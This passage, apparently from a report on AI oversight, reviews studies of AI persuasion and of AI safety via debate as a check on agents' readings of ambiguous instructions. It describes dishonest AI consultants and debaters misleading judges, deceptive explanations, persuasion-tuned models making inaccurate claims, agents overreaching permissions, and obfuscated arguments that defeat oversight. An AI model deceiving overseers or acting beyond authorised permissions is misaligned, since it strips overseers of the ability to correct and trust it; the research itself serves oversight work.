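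These results depend on quiz-takers who knew something about the questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, probability and logic that undergraduates in a trial run got right only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant discussed five of them with an AI assistant. People were more likely to side with a true claim than a false one only when they had been very confident in their own answer before the discussion. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the manager's own knowledge protected her by letting her reject some wrong readings.

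Jones and colleagues also varied whether the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent. So participants without feedback had no usable sign that the assistant was unreliable, even after four consecutive wrong answers, each with a full explanation.

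The result closest to a direct measurement of a and b is also the most discouraging. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch. Among those with no previous experience of AI, a written explanation led 76.7 per cent to switch when the suggestion was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. That ratio of 1.05 would raise the manager's confidence from 0.70 to 0.71.

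### What the explanation adds to the verdict

A listener might copy the AI's answer and ignore its reasons. To separate the effect of the answer from that of the reasons, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Each person then saw an AI's verdict on the headline, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise the rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The misleading explanation was that the headline was true because the organisation was launching a bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology".

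The detailed figures are in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). A bare wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason moved people a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction. So the reasons did have an effect of their own, and when the verdict was wrong the effect was harmful. (The earlier version also covers trivia questions, and its own illustration goes astray. It counts as true that an aeroplane's black box is black, and as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange, which it is.)

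Danry and colleagues emphasise that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But when people already lean towards the truth, an honest explanation has little room to change their ratings, and a misleading one has more. The difference therefore doesn't show that people accept wrong verdicts more often than right ones, and the quiz results suggest that they don't.

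Other findings matter more for an overseer. People found a misleading explanation of a false headline less credible when the verdict didn't follow from the reasons, even if the reasons were true. This is encouraging because valid reasoning is one of Jackson's factors. But scoring well on a test of careful reasoning didn't significantly protect people, and those who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a misleading explanation. GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote the explanations, and newer systems would presumably make fewer logical errors.

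*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found signs of an advantage for truth. Leading models strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories when told to do so, but very large changes in belief were more common when the models argued against a theory. Arguing against a theory also shifted people's willingness to post about it on social media roughly three times as far as arguing for it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an overseer whose view an argument has reversed has better evidence than one whose view it has shifted only slightly. That would support the objection adapted from Goodman and Greenland, that the strength of her conviction is evidence too.

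### Choosing the reply most likely to persuade

An AI system can already do something much like the ten-draft procedure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. For some of the models, the researchers added a reward model, a second system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which message would change a person's mind. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

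With open models from the Llama family, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for choosing among them to help much, as in the earlier case where ten drafts succeed or fail together. Their method was also weaker than the one in the example, because the reward model could only estimate the reader's reaction.

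Other ways of making the models more persuasive reduced their accuracy more. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But when a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed that instruction, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average across all settings was 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

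The false claims seem to be a side effect of arguing with so many facts. When the researchers told one Llama model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness doesn't always hold, since training the open models on successful past conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

Listeners didn't notice when claims were inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

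These findings don't measure whether a conclusion is right, since an agent could defend the correct reading of "records we no longer need" with a false claim about storage costs, or the wrong reading with only true statements. But they weaken the assumption, in the account of checkable evidence, that a persuader will hesitate to make a claim the reviewer can check. People in these conversations had little time and no particular reason to check anything, so checkable claims went unchallenged as easily as the rest. A manager who receives 22 claims would have to check a fair number of them before the threat of a check did much to deter false ones.

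### From quiz-takers to overseers

No experiment seems to have given an overseer an ambiguous instruction, had an AI argue for one reading of it, and varied how well the AI argued. Participants in the studies above were mostly paid volunteers or students with a small bonus at stake, and they answered quiz questions, rated headlines or gave opinions on public policy.

The reviewing tasks in research on oversight are closer to the manager's. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), participants checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences, some with help from an AI fact-checking assistant. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged whether an AI assistant's answers were right, some after seeing arguments. Unlike in the manager's case, the researchers could tell whether a reviewer had succeeded.

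The nearest match to the customer records is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the user had authorised. An overreaching action acts on a wrong reading of the user's permission, so the rate at which people approve such actions is a version of b. In an initial sample of 94 people, those in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions the system asked them about. People who had written their own permission rules in advance approved 66.8 per cent. But there were only 16 of them, and they were asked only about actions their rules had not already settled, so the higher figure isn't evidence that writing rules made people careless.

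The study compared ways of asking for permission and didn't vary the quality of the agent's arguments. It suggests that b can be around 0.4 before any effect of skill in persuasion. At that value, even a manager who accepted every right reading would only go from 0.70 to 0.85.

Applying the other results here is partly guesswork. A manager knows her own company better than a quiz-taker knows optical illusions, which should help her. But in the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The position an AI defends also matters. Jones and colleagues noticed that their assistants sometimes struggled to defend a wrong answer coherently. An agent defending the wrong reading of an ambiguous instruction would rarely have that trouble, because an ambiguous instruction gives some support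 to each reading. Laboratory figures for b may therefore be too low for this task.

The manager is also likely to be less guarded than the quiz-takers, who knew that their partner might mislead them, because she is using a tool that her company bought to help her. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study trusted the AI 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers. Their trust in the AI began high and fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. The manager might see no evidence that she had approved the wrong reading until a customer who orders every second Christmas tries to log in.

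## What debate experiments show about adding an opponent

When the Administrator's view of the fire-hall hours reached the Supreme Court, it had opponents on both sides. The men's lawyers wanted every hour counted and the company's wanted none, so both had reason to look for weaknesses in the Administrator's view. The manager with the customer records has no such opponent, but she could create one by giving a second AI system the same files and telling it to argue for the narrow reading.

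Adding a second advocate doesn't automatically help the overseer. Suppose each agent writes one draft and, as before, the right side persuades her 80 per cent of the time and the wrong side 20 per cent. If she picks at random when both drafts persuade her or neither does, she chooses the right reading 80 per cent of the time. If each agent instead shows her the best of ten drafts, the right side persuades her almost every time, but the wrong side also does so 89 per cent of the time. She then usually has to guess between two convincing cases, and her accuracy drops to about 55 per cent. An opponent is of little use against a skilled arguer unless it shows her what is wrong with the other side's case.

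### The debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems in contests of this kind. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, so that one system wins and the other loses.

The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues described the claim as empirical, so it could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

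Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of the passport or the service herself, because she only has to assess the last point on which the debaters still disagree.

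In principle, this lets her settle questions that she could not work through alone. Suppose the agent claims that 1,300 of 4,096 dormant accounts are past the retention period, and its opponent says the count is wrong. The agent has to say how many of the 1,300 are in each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one half's count must be wrong too, so the opponent picks that half and the agent divides it again. After twelve divisions they are arguing about one account, which the manager can look up. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

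Irving and colleagues also make the point using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can only make quick checks and hears from one adviser can settle the problems whose answers come with a short proof (the class called NP). With two perfect debaters, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes working out who would win certain long board games. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real debaters aren't perfect and a human judge makes mistakes that the idealised one doesn't.

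In their debates, unlike in litigation, nobody has to defend a falsehood. Both systems may give the same answer, and a debater can win by exposing a single misleading argument, even if the opponent's other arguments are good. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one.

The proposal's only experiment involved no people. Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. They then had the program judge debates in which two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could lie about a pixel. The program's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when the debater arguing for the false digit had to name it in advance, but only to 74.4 per cent when that debater could change its claim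 during the game. An overseer can similarly require an AI interpreter to state its reading before it hears any objections. Jackson's factor of consistency also supports this requirement.

A program that judges a debate by reading pixels can't be swayed by a debater's charm. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from later in 2018, left open whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

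### Judging with one adviser

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, the baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single expert argues for one of two answers, with an even chance that it is correct, and the judge can question the expert before deciding. Liu and colleagues' quiz has the same structure, with a persuader arguing for a randomly chosen answer.

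Because the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is the average of a, the rate at which she accepts right answers, and 1 − b, the rate at which she rejects wrong ones. If her accuracy is 50 per cent, she accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so being persuaded is no evidence that an answer is right.

### What the judge can't see

Early experiments showed no sign of a benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people a question about a long passage, with one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make them more accurate. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a counterargument to each side. Freelance writers wrote these and earned a bonus when a judge chose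 the answer they had defended. Judges who saw only the passage and selected quotations from it were right 74.8 per cent of the time, while those who also read the arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2 per cent of the time. The difference could easily be chance.

These judges could look at the passage themselves for up to five minutes. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, which the debaters had read but the judges could not see. The judges had only what the debaters wrote and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect reader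 would have scored only about 92.5 per cent, because some questions had no clear answer.

Hiding the story from the judge is a way to imitate an AI that is more capable than its overseer. Irving and colleagues had suggested it because in 2018 no AI system could out-argue people, and it is easier to arrange for a debater to know more than the judge than to think better. Hiding the story also changes what an opponent contributes, because if one debater leaves out the line that decides the question, the other can quote it. In the consultancies, 52 per cent of the judges' mistakes involved a dishonest consultant from whom they had failed to get the key evidence. Judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together (402 characters to 362).

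The manager is in much the same position with the retention policy. When the agent argued alone, its silence about the policy was only weak evidence, because it might never have opened the document. A second agent that has read the policy and is arguing for the narrow reading would quote the relevant clause. She would still need some way to know that the quotation is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin is never revealed.

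Michael and colleagues also replaced the human arguers with OpenAI's GPT-4, and the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debates and 80 per cent after consultancies. This happened because GPT-4 was much worse than the human consultants at defending wrong answers. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40 per cent of the time, so b was 0.40 and a must have been about 0.88. With GPT-4, b was only 0.13 and a was 0.74. For a manager who starts at 0.70, being persuaded by the human consultant would justify a confidence of 0.84, and being persuaded by GPT-4 would justify 0.93. Being persuaded by the consultant who was worse at deceiving was therefore stronger evidence, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the ten drafts. The evidence for this is thin, since there were fewer than 100 consultancies of each kind and human debaters differ from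 GPT-4 in more than skill.

Michael and colleagues concluded that as arguers improve, debate should become more reliable and consultancy less so. Two studies give some support to the prediction about debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the source text from the judge, used language models as debaters and selected for persuasiveness. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the human judges were 88 per cent accurate after a debate and 60 per cent accurate when they answered unaided. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found a similar trend for models that grew stronger by training against themselves.

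These experiments are the best evidence so far that skill can make persuasion a better guide to the truth, as in the earlier case where a more skilful agent raised the ratio of a to b from 4 to 6. However, both debaters had the skill, and they could quote from a text that the judge did not have.

Debate has done less well without that text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with language models as judges. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly, and it could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. This would be the closer comparison if the manager's AI had no documents that she lacked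 and was only better at reasoning.

### Judges who already have a view

The judges of the science-fiction debates had no prior opinion about the stories, whereas overseers often have one about what an instruction means. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. The 68 participants, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones, judged whether specific claims about it were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and could cite scientific sources. The participants completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

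Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4 to 60.0. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a 15.2-point advantage for people with mainstream beliefs, which is the gap between that group's final accuracy under debate and under consultancy. Debate itself raised the group's accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 7.5. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

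The consultancy results let us calculate a and b directly. People agreed with the consultant in 84 per cent of sessions when it argued for the right answer and in 63 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Before hearing it, they already held its position in 62 and 39 per cent of sessions, respectively. Agreement rose in both conditions, but the ratio between the two rates fell from 1.6 to 1.3. The ratio also fell for Claude's listeners in the quiz. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, they ended with the right answer in only 49.3 per cent of sessions.

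Debate also made people's confidence more reliable. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is lower when stated confidence is closer to the truth. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. A person who always said "fifty-fifty" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges, and gave some of them the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. The judges with these personas were 78.5 per cent accurate after debates, compared with 69.8 per cent for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so their human results cover only COVID-19.

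### Claude Opus 4.5 before human judges

Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a much stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in a session, and chose again. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each and no privileged access to the correct answer. They balanced the groups so that about half of participants began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

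Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy produced no meaningful change (51.25 to 48.75 per cent). Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and only 4 switched the other way. Of the 80 who talked to a consultant, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. The consultant was quite persuasive, changing about two minds in five, but the changes bore no relation to the truth. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

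The difference between the set-ups is less certain than it looks from these figures. People in the debate group started ten points lower, which left them more room to improve. Their final accuracy was only nine points above the consultancy group's, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The 57.6 per cent score is also not clearly better than guessing. It means 53 right answers out of 92, and random guessing would produce at least that many about one time in eleven.

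Limits on the evidence debaters could show the judges may explain part of this. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that research had found supersonic travel not to be viable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had no verified quotation to settle the disagreement, and the study's rules forbade her to look it up. The answer key may also have been a problem. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them, and one statement labeled true says that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which an informed person could reasonably dispute.

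The gain did seem to extend beyond the question debated. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same subject. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as those who answered the question they had read about, though this was not significantly better than chance either.

People who were confident after reading a debate were more often right. In one pool of readers, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 74.0 per cent of those who were at least 75 per cent sure. This further supports counting the strength of the manager's conviction as evidence. Accuracy hardly rose with confidence beyond that level. Among those at least 85 per cent sure, just over a quarter of the pool, 75.0 per cent were right.

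### Judges who are themselves AI systems

An organisation with thousands of AI readings to review would want to automate the judge. Carro and colleagues tested eight language models in that role, with mixed results. Most could already answer many of the questions correctly. After debates, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a change just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

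To imitate human judges who start out wrong, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false general belief. Debate tended to harden Claude Sonnet 4's position. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with a false one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved greatly with a false belief, from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, but was still wrong about four times out of five. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that telling a model to hold a belief is an odd substitute for the model having one, since their prompts asked it both to stay in character and to change its mind for good reasons.

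### More than one judge

The highest human accuracy came from combining judges' votes. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' verdicts were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. With equal weights, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from existing data rather than having real panels vote.

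Voting helps when judges are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 58 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 62 per cent of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each is right 44 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 41 per cent of the time. In the experiment, weighted groups reached 44.4 per cent when most members began with a false belief and 86.1 per cent when most began with a true one.

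Discussing the debate in groups did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The most direct evidence on whether persuasion favours the truth comes from discussion among AI judges. Carro and colleagues put three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave a bare majority one belief and the rest the opposite, and let them argue after a debate. On panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels of seven showed the same pattern. This suggests that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones, which would undercut the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

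The evidence for this tilt is weak. In an analysis that allowed for the judges' confidence, the difference between right and wrong minorities was not statistically significant. The copies may also have held their false beliefs more stubbornly than their true ones, which would produce the same figures. And the tilt reversed on panels of seven that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas. On those panels, outnumbered judges with the wrong answer switched 27.8 per cent of the time, and those with the right answer 11.1 per cent. There is firmer evidence that judges drifted towards the majority view, so a panel of copies of one model is a poor safeguard against a mistake that the copies share.

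### What winning a debate is worth

To apply these accuracy rates to the manager, suppose she starts with a probability of 0.70 that her agent's reading is right, watches it debate an opponent, and judges as accurately as the people in each experiment, whichever side is right.

| Experiment | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Confidence in the agent's reading if she sides with it after a debate | Confidence if she sides against it |
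|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human arguers | 74% | 84% | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The tasks, judges and debaters all changed between experiments, so the fall from the top of the table to the bottom isn't a trend over time. Comparing the accuracy columns is safer. In three of the four experiments, people were about ten points more accurate with an opponent than without one. In the fourth, the single adviser lied too poorly to mislead people much. So an opponent does make people more likely to be persuaded of the truth, at least when the alternative is an adviser who is wrong half the time.

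The confidence columns are less reassuring, because only the first row reaches the 90 per cent certainty the manager needs before accepting the broad reading. She needs that much because deleting live accounts is much worse than keeping useless ones. The judges in that row heard trained human debaters and saw verified quotations. In the last row, the agent's reading would be more likely right than wrong even if the agent lost the debate. If the two mistakes were equally bad, she would do better to ignore her own verdict and accept the agent's reading.

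The manager's accuracy could be higher than in the last row, because she knows her company, whereas about half of the participants in that experiment began with a false general belief about the subject. But if she already thinks of dormant accounts as clutter, she would start in a similar position to the participants with false beliefs, who never got above 48 per cent in any of Carro and colleagues' set-ups.

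## Why an overseer can still side with the wrong reading

An opponent can show the manager the right objection and still lose. In the debate experiments, people gave the wrong verdict in 16 to 42 per cent of cases. Some of the reasons lie in how people judge, and others would apply to any overseer with limited time.

### Checking the critic or taking its word

Suppose the second agent tells the manager that section 4 of the retention policy protects seasonal customers. She can read section 4, or she can see only that one AI system wants to delete the accounts and another objects, and side with whichever sounds more confident. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found signs that an opponent helps only if the judge checks the claims.

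In one experiment, a strong language model solved programming problems or abstract grid puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. Under consultancy, the strong model argued for its own solution. Under debate, another instance of the same model acted as a critic and explained why it agreed or disagreed with the solution. Neither the consultant nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic could only help it evaluate what was already there, whereas debaters on the science-fiction stories could reveal hidden evidence.

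Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is harder to inflate than accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for verdicts of "right" and one for verdicts of "wrong". The F1 score for "right" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers the judge calls right that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that she calls right). The score for "wrong" is calculated the same way. If 70 of the agent's 100 readings are right, a manager who accepts all of them is 70 per cent accurate. But her F1 is 0.82 for "right" and zero for "wrong", so her macro-F1 is only 0.41. If she accepts 80 per cent of the right readings and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, her macro-F1 is 0.78.

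| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
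| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped on three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. In those three, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the notation used so far, the critic lowered b while a stayed about the same, which is what the manager needs if a wrong deletion is her worst outcome.

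On the two pairings where debate did nothing, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. The judges also behaved differently. They took the critic's words as testimony to summarise, where the other judges took them as claims to verify. The small gpt-oss model worked through the problem itself in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, and in 31 per cent when a critic spoke as well. Adding an apparently expert objector made this judge do less of its own work. (The checking rates come from a review of transcripts that ended in correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judges did when they were wrong.)

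A manager who accepts the critic's objection without reading it is practising deferential *Skidmore* again, but deferring to a different AI. Checking the objection has a limit too, because even the diligent judges who benefited from debate did only about as well as their critic, scoring within three points of its macro-F1.

Almost all of the gain came from a single critique. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges on the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. This is a little surprising, because the verdict in the holiday example depended on the reply about expedited passports. A judge who can test an objection herself may have less need for the other side's answer to it. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not make up for the lack of a critic, and a gap remained between consultancy and debate.

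Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law, because it rests on five pairings. The better critic and the checking judge were also either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. They also didn't test tasks where no program can confirm the answer. A judge can trace code by hand on the input the critic names. The manager can open section 4, but if the critic says that the broad reading "isn't what the company meant", she has much less to check.

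### Verdicts that follow the style

Detective puzzles are closer to a dispute over an instruction, because both sides work from the same facts and disagree about what they show. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about such a puzzle. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the original puzzle had suspected most, usually a tempting choice. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. The judges had not read the story and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

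In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's arguments to appeal to one of four common biases: the influence of first impressions, a preference for longer answers, a tendency to overlook faulty logic, or respect for technical language. The altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study can't show which of them matters.

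The researchers showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, so the 8.6 points don't measure the effect of a typical change in style. But the figure may be a fair guide to the effect of an agent that tries out drafts on a simulated reader, because that agent would be selecting text in the same way.

A more serious limitation is that when Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches, they left the other side's as they were. The opponent was therefore answering the original argument and had no chance to point out that a step didn't follow or that a paragraph was padding. The paper's conclusion that rhetoric works even when the other side can respond goes further than this design allows. The experiment is a good test of whether people see through such arguments unaided, but it shows little about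 whether a live opponent would help them.

After giving their verdicts, only 30 per cent of people could say which side was biased. They had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and someone who has just voted against a side is probably more willing to call it biased.

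The order of speaking seems to have mattered at least as much as the style. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. So they sided with the first speaker almost as often when it was wrong (59 per cent) as when it was right (63 per cent). Each of the four stories always had the same speaking order, so part of the difference could be because some stories were easier. A more hopeful finding is that judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the others who gave reasons. Looking for physical evidence may help, or the stories that had more of it may have been easier.

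Suppose the manager accepts 80 per cent of right readings and 20 per cent of wrong ones. As a rough estimate, adding 8.6 points to both rates lowers her confidence in a reading she has accepted from 90 to 88 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent certainty she needs before deleting accounts.

### A flaw that nobody can find

The opponent may not know what is wrong with the agent's case, although we have assumed so far that it does. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they ran with human debaters and judges. They kept revising the rules to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or changing what their words meant partway through, but one tactic still worked. A dishonest debater could often present an argument so long that neither side could say which step was wrong, even though both knew the conclusion was false. This is called an obfuscated argument.

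A person can know that an argument contains an error without being able to find it, just as they can know that a number isn't prime without knowing its factors. If an odd number n is prime, 2^(n − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13.

Anyone can factor 91 by trial. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be hard to factor. A computer can quickly establish that it isn't prime, but no known method would find its factors in a practical amount of time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below a certain size and none above. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range until it found a factor.

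Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that the test is far easier to check than the claim about factors, so failing to find a mistake means more for the test. They were more worried by their physics questions, about topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string, where they could find no feature that distinguished the obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

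Something similar could happen with the customer records. In the earlier dispute over 4,096 accounts, the opponent always knew which half of the list to challenge, because it could count each half. Now suppose the agent claims that none of the 4,096 accounts belongs to a customer who will come back. The opponent has processed enough customer databases to be nearly certain that somebody will, but it can't tell who, so it has to guess at each of the twelve divisions. If there is exactly one such customer, the opponent will guess right all twelve times in only one debate out of 4,096. Nearly all the debates will therefore end at an account whose customer won't come back, and the agent will appear to have been right.

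The manager can't solve this by siding with the opponent whenever it insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because an opponent could say that about any long argument, including a sound one. Sound and flawed arguments look much the same to her. In both cases, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says it is likely, and any step she checks is correct, or almost always is. Two of Jackson's factors don't help her here, because an obfuscated argument is thorough and nearly all of its reasoning is valid.

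Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two, and each had about 30 claims when less than half finished. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim. If a conclusion depends on 30 steps, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 74 per cent chance that every step is right. If each has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, that falls to 40 per cent. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may justify trust only in arguments short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter.

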